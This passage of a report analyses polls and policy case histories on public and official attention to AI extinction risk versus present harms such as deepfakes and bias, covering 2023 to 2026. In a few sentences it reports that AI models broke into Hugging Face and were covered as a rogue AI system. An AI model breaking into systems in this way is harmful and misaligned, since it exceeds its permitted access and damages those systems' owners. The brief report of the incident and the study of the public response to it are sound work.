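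Worry about present harms rose alongside worry about extinction in 2025. Between March and June, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and the share very concerned about people meeting less often face to face rose from 41 to 46 percent. These increases are some evidence against the distraction hypothesis as it applies to readers, although a general rise in negative views of AI could hide a small distraction effect. The share of workers concerned about losing their own jobs or hours to AI was about the same in spring 2026 (36 percent) as in July 2023 (35 percent), though it seems to have dipped in late 2024, when 72 percent of respondents told YouGov they were not concerned.

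Polls by Bentley University and Gallup showed a similar reversal. Attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in one year, according to Semafor. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent, though Gallup (2026) notes it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

The British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, suggests that overall trends can miss differences in how people view particular uses of AI. In its third wave, people choosing between two uses of AI cared more about what the AI was for than about its risks and benefits. They liked AI that detects cancer and disliked AI that marks homework or predicts who will fail to repay a loan. An investigation into lending software could therefore change many people's minds about that software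 without changing their general opinion of AI.

### Polls around the September warnings

AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September 2026, just after the height of the argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Earlier polls had found figures close to its 64 percent, so coverage of the argument probably does not explain the result. In January, 60 percent of voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71 percent in early May.

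These polls do not form a proper series because the pollsters offered different answer options. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Among the rest, 75 percent said "too quickly", compared with about 65 percent of those who gave AP-NORC an opinion. That difference is large enough to hide a moderate change in opinion in either direction.

When Quinnipiac repeated a question in September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Answers to other questions did change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact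 of AI* followed the same week's warnings. Perhaps people took the warnings seriously but thought they had little to do with their own daily lives.

Political loyalty seems to affect how people respond. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent by September 2026. The amount of coverage alone can't explain that split, because in the 27-country count of news from 2022 to 2024, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones. Who gave the warnings and which politicians dismissed them probably mattered as well.

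### Two questions about the end of humanity

Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov found in spring 2026 that 45 percent were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. A person can believe that something threatens humanity and still expect humanity to survive it, so Quinnipiac's question is much easier to agree with. Also, 18 percent of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion.

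The September news came between the two polls and may explain some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because YouGov's September figure was only 61 percent even among liberals.

In another YouGov survey, from February and March 2026, 41 percent of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45 percent who were concerned about AI a few weeks later. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that people respond partly to the word "AI" and don't work out a probability.

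Polls of the same public can therefore support quite different headlines. During the September episode, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. An editor using YouGov's spring figures could truthfully have written that most Americans did not say they were worried about that risk.

### Hearing of a risk, worrying about it and putting it first

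Pollsters measure public attention to a risk in at least three ways, and people often treat the results as interchangeable. Surveys can measure whether respondents have heard of the risk, whether they worry about it when a pollster brings it up, or, most demandingly, whether they name it unprompted as one of the most important problems.

The AI risk people know best can differ from the one that worries them most. In a British poll by Public First (2024), people were most familiar with the risk that AI would cause unemployment, but most worried about fake images or videos made to hurt someone's reputation. Worry can also grow without people feeling better informed. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, compared with 45 percent in March 2026.

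The gap between worry and priority is larger. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters listed AI among their two top issues. Twenty-five percent expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 percent expected it and included AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a political priority.

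Some of these voters may have agreed that extinction was likely without giving it much thought. Others may believe it but doubt that a politician could do anything about it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion could change very quickly.

McCombs measures agenda-setting by the priority the public gives to issues. By that measure, the press had not put AI high on the public's agenda before September 2026, whichever type of risk it emphasised. Even The Argument's poll is an imperfect test if voters picked their issues from a list. In May 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to let Britons describe AI's likely impact in their own words, but because respondents had just heard the word "AI", their answers can't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted.

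### Present harms and extinction in the same survey

When a single survey covers both, present harms usually come out well ahead. These are some of the shares of Americans who told YouGov in spring 2026 that they were very concerned:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
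| Stronger social biases | 37% |
| The end of the human race | 18% |

Extinction ranked below all fifteen other harms. This matches the order in most of the news counts, but bias, the most common worry in news articles about AI ethics, ranked last of the fifteen. Reduced human oversight ranked second. It could mean a benefits office letting software decide or the start of a wider loss of control, so people who ranked it highly were not clearly putting present harms first.

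Deception is also the top concern in surveys that don't ask about extinction. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 Americans in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI. Respondents worried most about fake photos and audio that could influence an election, followed by scams that use AI-generated calls or messages to trick people into giving up personal information. They worried much less about robots caring for the elderly.

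Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. The question doesn't separate near-term from long-term risk, since a terrorist with a more capable AI system is also a long-term risk. But the result suggests that rogue AI is not Americans' main fear, even just after weeks of news about a rogue AI system.

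AP-NORC found less of a difference when it asked what the government should do. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. They rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

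AI tends to rank lower when surveys limit how many risks respondents can choose. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, the leading answers were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent), and a pandemic (26 percent).

### Other explanations for the trends

Even a perfect match between press coverage and public concern would not show that the coverage caused the concern, because people were also using AI more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

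It is unclear whether using AI makes people more or less worried. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Palm and colleagues found that people who had used tools such as ChatGPT were less concerned about the eight outcomes, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Perhaps a capable chatbot makes superintelligence more believable and everyday uses less alarming. Or people who already found AI impressive may have been more likely to try it.

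Social media is another rival explanation. Coxon announced his resignation on X, so many people may have seen it there before any journalist reported it. Real events matter too, since someone worried about the break-in at Hugging Face may be reacting to what the AI models did rather than to how newspapers described it.

Differences between countries don't show whether news coverage shapes opinion either. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Piper and Pearman found a more cautionary tone in North American news, which is consistent with coverage making readers more nervous. But editors may also write for readers who are already nervous, and people in fast-growing economies may have better reasons to welcome new technology.

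### How to isolate the effect of news

A panel study, which interviews the same people several times, would come closer to an answer. Researchers would record each person's news sources, social media and use of AI along with their worries. Suppose concern about extinction had risen between August and late September 2026 from 40 to 50 percent among people who followed the news closely, and from 38 to 41 percent among people who didn't. The extra seven points would be some evidence that the news had an effect, provided the two groups' use of AI and social media had changed by similar amounts. If the same interviews covered bias and jobs, researchers could also test the distraction hypothesis over weeks instead of minutes.

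Survey organisations already have much of what is needed to track how individuals' views of AI change with what they read. Pew and AP-NORC recruit respondents from standing panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time, and broke down the answers by how much people used AI. But these organisations mostly publish percentages for whole groups, which don't show who changed their minds or what they had been reading.

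The alternative is to compare weekly polls with weekly counts of news stories in a time series. Sisco and colleagues used a similar method for the pandemic. YouGov asks its question about AI and extinction too rarely for this kind of comparison.

Because the Hugging Face attack came weeks before Coxon's resignation, polls could help separate their effects on public concern. The attack is the likelier cause if concern rose in July and August, but the new framing and the warnings from insiders probably mattered more if it rose only after 8 September. Pollsters who were interviewing people the week of the resignation could compare answers given just before it with those given just after. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a panel study that links people's worries about AI to the news they followed.

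## Policy attention: experiments, surveys of officials and case histories

Governments can act on a danger that few voters rank first. News coverage could have influenced ministers, legislators and their advisers even if it never made AI a priority for the public.

### How coverage reaches officials, and how officials reach the news

Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, give three reasons why politicians respond to the news. They pick up its priorities as other readers do, and they use it to communicate with each other. Most importantly, they take coverage as a sign of what the public wants or soon will want. Coverage can therefore influence politicians even when they misjudge public opinion. For example, a minister who often sees front-page stories about AI causing human extinction might call a summit on it, even if most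 voters are more concerned about rent.

People who want a policy can also use the press to get it. An official might leak a draft, or a campaign group might release a statement on a slow news day. The news story then comes before the policy but isn't its original cause.

Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 earlier studies of whether the news affects politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, and four found hardly any. The two trace much of the disagreement to what researchers counted as politics. Those who found strong effects had looked at speeches and other public statements, which Walgrave and Van Aelst call the symbolic agenda. Researchers who looked at laws and spending, the substantial agenda, found much weaker effects. Fast reactions are usually symbolic because laws take years to pass.

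Some researchers expect news coverage to influence politicians most when an issue is new, when one body is clearly responsible for it and when the stories point to a solution. AI was a new issue for most politicians in 2023. But that year's statement on extinction risk from AI didn't ask for a particular law, so by this reasoning it should have been more likely to lead to speeches and meetings than to legislation.

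Government policy also influences newspaper coverage. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, studied American spending on defence, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. They counted sentences in 17 newspapers about spending increases, subtracted those about decreases, and compared the result with actual budgets and with surveys on whether the government spent too little or too much. Because the surveys took place in spring and Congress usually settled budgets in autumn, they could see which changed first.

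Coverage early in the year predicted that year's spending decisions about as well as public opinion did, but this effect disappeared when the analysis used coverage from closer to the decisions. The evidence that newspapers followed opinion and policy was stronger and more robust. Much AI news probably follows them too. For example, a week of stories about a government summit is mainly evidence that the government influenced the press.

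The evidence that news increases public discussion is better. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. Over the following week, the stories increased Twitter discussion of the policy area by a total of about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. The experiment did not test whether politicians noticed.

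### Emails to state legislators

The strongest study of politicians' attention to AI predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators, an experiment they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Each legislator got one of six messages at random. The email offered a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one stressing economic and international competition and the other social and ethical effects.

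One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar that December.

According to the abstract of the full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 legislators in the control group responded, about 134 in an equally large group that got stories would have. The researchers treat the two approaches as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and in legislatures with more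 staff and longer sessions.

A story about one man's wrongful arrest could interest state legislators about as much as one about competition between superpowers, even though their job includes attracting business to their state. That is encouraging for reporters who cover present harms. But none of the emails was about extinction, so the experiment doesn't show which type of risk interests legislators more. The result also may not apply to journalism, because the emails came from a think tank, while a newspaper story also reaches a legislator's voters.

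Clicking on a story is also weak evidence that a legislator will vote for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A legislator who reads about Robert Williams may conclude that the police made a mistake and that no new law is needed.

Researchers could adapt the design to test the distraction hypothesis on legislators by sending three versions of an email. One group would receive an email about the wrongful arrest, another a warning about loss of control, and a third both. If legislators in the third group were less likely to open the link about the arrest than those in the first, the warning would have drawn some of their attention away from it.

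### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The second survey took place as the extinction statement was making headlines. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

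Officials also became gloomier about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. In 2022, 37 percent expected it to be positive and 35 percent negative. A year later the figures were 22 and 55 percent.

Their views on particular policies did not change significantly. In the two surveys combined, 80 percent wanted stricter data privacy rules, 55 percent wanted stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions and 52 percent wanted bias audits of hiring software. If warnings of extinction had distracted these officials from present harms, support for such rules should have dropped in 2023. Estimated support for hiring audits and sentencing rules instead rose slightly, though the changes were small enough to be chance.

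This is useful evidence against distraction, but it can't rule out a modest effect. Each official saw only five of the 15 policy questions, so about 170 people answered each question each year. In groups that small, a drop of less than about ten percentage points could easily go undetected. Officials also did not have to choose between policies.

Views on most of AI's specific effects also looked stable, but this result depends on how the researchers treated "don't know" answers. Their main analysis counted these as neutral. When they estimated the missing opinions instead, officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation.

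The survey also does not show that the news caused any of these changes, because ChatGPT itself came out between the two surveys and the researchers questioned different people each time. In one small experiment, they asked some officials to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100 before judging AI's effects, but this made no significant difference. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, funded the study, but the questions listed in the paper include none about extinction or loss of control.

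### Congress and the New York Times

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether news influenced national politicians. It compared New York Times articles on AI from 2017 to 2019 with tweets about AI by members of Congress and nearly five million tweets by the public. It then tested whether one group writing unusually often about AI in a week was associated with another group also doing so.

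In weeks when the Times published one standard deviation more AI articles than usual, members of Congress posted about 13 percent more tweets about AI. But more tweets from Congress also predicted about 9 percent more Times articles, so both may have been reacting to the same events. When Schiff analysed the Times, Congress and the public together and allowed for delays, the Times's apparent influence on Congress became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The public's influence on Congress was larger and more robust.

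More Times coverage of AI as a source of innovation was associated with 18 percent more congressional tweets of the same kind. For ethics, the increase was about 14 percent and was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that politicians ignored stories about bias, because the two estimates are similar and members of Congress averaged only about two ethics tweets a week. The ethics frame also included safety, so it did not fully separate present harms from long-term risk. Tweets are part of the symbolic agenda, where Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect news to have the most effect.

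### Britain and the Bletchley summit

Britain in 2023 looks like the clearest case of warnings in the press turning into policy:

- **March:** The government announced plans for a taskforce on the models behind systems like ChatGPT.
- **13 April:** The Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's essay on "god-like AI".
- **24 May:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
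- **30 May:** The statement on extinction came out and reached the front pages.
- **7 June:** The government announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- **June:** Hogarth became chair of the taskforce.
- **26 October:** Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute.
- **1–2 November:** The summit took place at Bletchley Park.

Sunak noticed the warnings. LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reported that he seemed to accept the comparison in the extinction statement but wanted to avoid "scaremongering". When a reporter asked him about existential risk that June, he talked about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. In October he quoted the statement word for word and warned of losing control of AI completely, though only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases",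 according to the UK government's transcript, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) led with the extinction comparison, although he had also spoken about fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse.

The dates give less support to the idea that front-page coverage started the policy attention. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak and the company heads discussed risks from disinformation to existential threats six days before the extinction statement. *The Case for Journalism on AI* says Hogarth's essay reportedly helped create the political will for the taskforce. But the government had announced the taskforce a month before the essay appeared, and at first described its purpose largely as building British capability. The essay may have helped turn the taskforce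 towards safety, and it probably helped Hogarth get the job of leading it.

One rival explanation is lobbying. The company heads had direct access to Sunak, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind advised the government and signed the extinction statement. Another is national ambition. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) described Britain's leading role as a coup for Sunak, given the country's reduced standing since Brexit. Ambition explains why he wanted a summit, but not why he chose safety as its subject, since he could have led one on AI in medicine.

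Cabinet papers would help decide between these explanations. If officials had proposed a safety summit before 30 May, the front pages could have influenced only its timing or tone. If the first proposal dates from the following week and cites the coverage, there is a much stronger case that the press helped bring about the summit.

The summit concentrated on the most capable models, but its agenda was broader than its reputation suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records four roundtables on risks, one about loss of control and the others about misuse, unpredictable advances, and harm to society, including bias and disrupted elections. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* quoted the BBC's report that some experts thought the summit had "got its priorities wrong" by overlooking jobs and energy use. The companies promised governments early access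 to their models, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found few details of how this would work.

### What happened to "safety"

The word "safety" gradually disappeared from the names of the summits and the British institute. Wikipedia's *AI Safety Summit* lists the next two meetings as the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. The Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes. The Paris programme gave much more room to jobs, culture and investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

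Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Economic and diplomatic aims explain these changes better than fading news coverage of extinction does, though the fading coverage could have made them easier. France wanted to attract investment and promote its own AI companies. Britain wanted good relations with the new Trump administration, which disliked both regulation and talk of bias. Trump's election cannot explain the name "AI Action Summit", which France chose before he won. The organisers' correspondence might show whether they thought the public had lost interest in safety or whether they simply had other plans.

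### Washington's advisers

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics told Politico that the network Open Philanthropy funded was steering Washington's attention towards remote catastrophes and away from present harms.

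Such advisers could well have more influence than outside lobbyists. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which information from lobbyists did not change legislators' positions. The same kind of information had an effect when it came from a legislative staff member. A fellow in a senator's office is closer to a staff member than to a lobbyist, though the fellows also did ordinary office work and Horizon said it did not direct their views.

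Politico's reports make the influence of the press harder to measure. Coefficient Giving is also the Tarbell Center's main funder, so if coverage of long-term risk and policy on it both increased, one reason could be that the same donor was paying people in newsrooms and in Washington. A researcher could compare offices that received a fellow with offices that requested one but did not get one. Comparing them with all other offices would be misleading, because offices that request an AI adviser are already interested in AI.

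Politicians also heard from the industry in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented technology companies. Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023 was a major news story. Senators who attended heard the warnings directly, so even a close match between headlines and senators' concerns could have arisen because both came from the same few speakers.

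### From the September warnings to the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Trump had spent the middle of the month calling fears about AI a hoax. Taken alone, the dates suggest that he gave in to the press coverage.

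The accord is voluntary, and at first it looked like the fast symbolic reaction that Walgrave and Van Aelst describe. But in December Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Whether this constrains the companies depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

At least three other things could have produced the accord. AI models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave the government a reason to act before Coxon said anything. Company heads may have preferred a voluntary agreement to a law. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast.

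Dated drafts would be the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations. If the White House was already negotiating in August, Coxon's resignation and the television coverage can only have hurried or altered an existing plan. If talks began after 12 September, when the company heads called for a slowdown, either their request or the coverage of it could have been decisive. Deciding between those two would require an account from Trump's staff, who may not know which one they were responding to.

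### Euractiv and the EU's AI Act

*The Case for Journalism on AI* says that detailed reporting by Euractiv, a Brussels news site, helped policymakers understand why the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. It adds in a footnote that this claim is anecdotal.

The claim is plausible, because negotiators in Brussels often learn from leaked documents what other governments want. But the timing shows that neither Euractiv's later reporting nor the doom coverage of 2023 put general-purpose AI on the agenda. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, mainly regulated particular uses of AI. National governments were discussing general-purpose systems by that November, and in December 2022 they adopted a position that included those systems, which they had drafted before ChatGPT came out.

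The hardest fight came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, which young companies in France and Germany were building. Euractiv published the three governments' position, which gave opponents of that position time to organise before the final talks. In December negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that posed a "systemic risk". They presumed this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

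Campaigners, companies and ChatGPT's popularity also influenced the outcome. A researcher could isolate the effect of the leaks by comparing successive drafts with the dates of Euractiv's articles and asking negotiators what they already knew. If a clause changed just after a leak, at the request of someone who had not seen the document before then, that would be good evidence that the press influenced the text. The useful journalism in this case was technical reporting for a specialist audience, which didn't need to frighten readers to be useful.

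### Whether rules on present harms stalled

Rules on bias, privacy and deepfakes mostly advanced in 2023, though the policy version of the distraction hypothesis predicts that they would slow down as existential risk gained attention. Hatz and colleagues report that American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills that year, a rise of 440 percent, which implies about 35 in 2022. Fourteen became law. Six states passed privacy reforms that limited automated profiling, and three passed laws on deepfakes in political advertising. In Congress, the number of AI bills rose from 88 to 181.

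The trend towards practical subjects continued. Hogan Lovells' *How U.S. states are shaping AI legislation* describes a later analysis of more than 200 bills in 42 states, which found lawmakers turning to targeted rules in areas such as health care and chatbots. Legislators might have passed even more laws without the extinction warnings, so these figures don't rule out some harm, but any distraction was too weak to prevent a large increase.

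Some governments dealt with both near-term and long-term AI risks in one document. Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and told agencies to address discrimination in housing and criminal justice. The EU's AI Act includes rules on systemic risk, bans on some kinds of surveillance, and requirements for hiring and credit software. Britain's Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, became law on 26 October 2023, the same day Sunak gave a speech about losing control of AI.

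Spending is the best evidence that warnings about extinction distracted the British government from nearer-term harms. It gave its taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators, which handle much of the everyday work on privacy and discrimination, deal with AI. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* praised the summit but noted that the government still had much to do at home on privacy, bias and misinformation. However, the spending shows distraction only if the regulators would have received more had nobody warned about extinction. That seems doubtful, since the government had already decided against new AI legislation in March 2023, before the warnings reached the front pages.

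California offers a more direct comparison. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. The bill on long-term risk had taken up a great deal of legislators' time and press attention that summer, but the deepfake laws still passed. They were much easier to pass because hardly any powerful company wanted to defend fake pornography. Rules on bias affect far more businesses, so the deepfake laws are a poor guide to how such rules would fare.

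The hypothesis also implies that present harms should have gained attention when governments lost interest in extinction. In 2025 this happened for deepfakes but not for bias. In May, Trump signed a federal law against intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. But on his first day back in office he had revoked Biden's order, which covered both safety tests and discrimination. Britain's renamed institute set bias aside. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, while those for general-purpose models had already begun to apply. The Act had always scheduled the general-purpose rules first, and the Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and the cost to business, so the difference in timing doesn't necessarily show a preference for addressing long-term risk.

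Party politics probably matters more to rules on bias than competition with extinction risk for attention does. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how the American parties at first appeared to agree on AI policy and then divided over it. A legislator who sees bias audits as a left-wing cause will oppose them whether or not extinction risk is being discussed.
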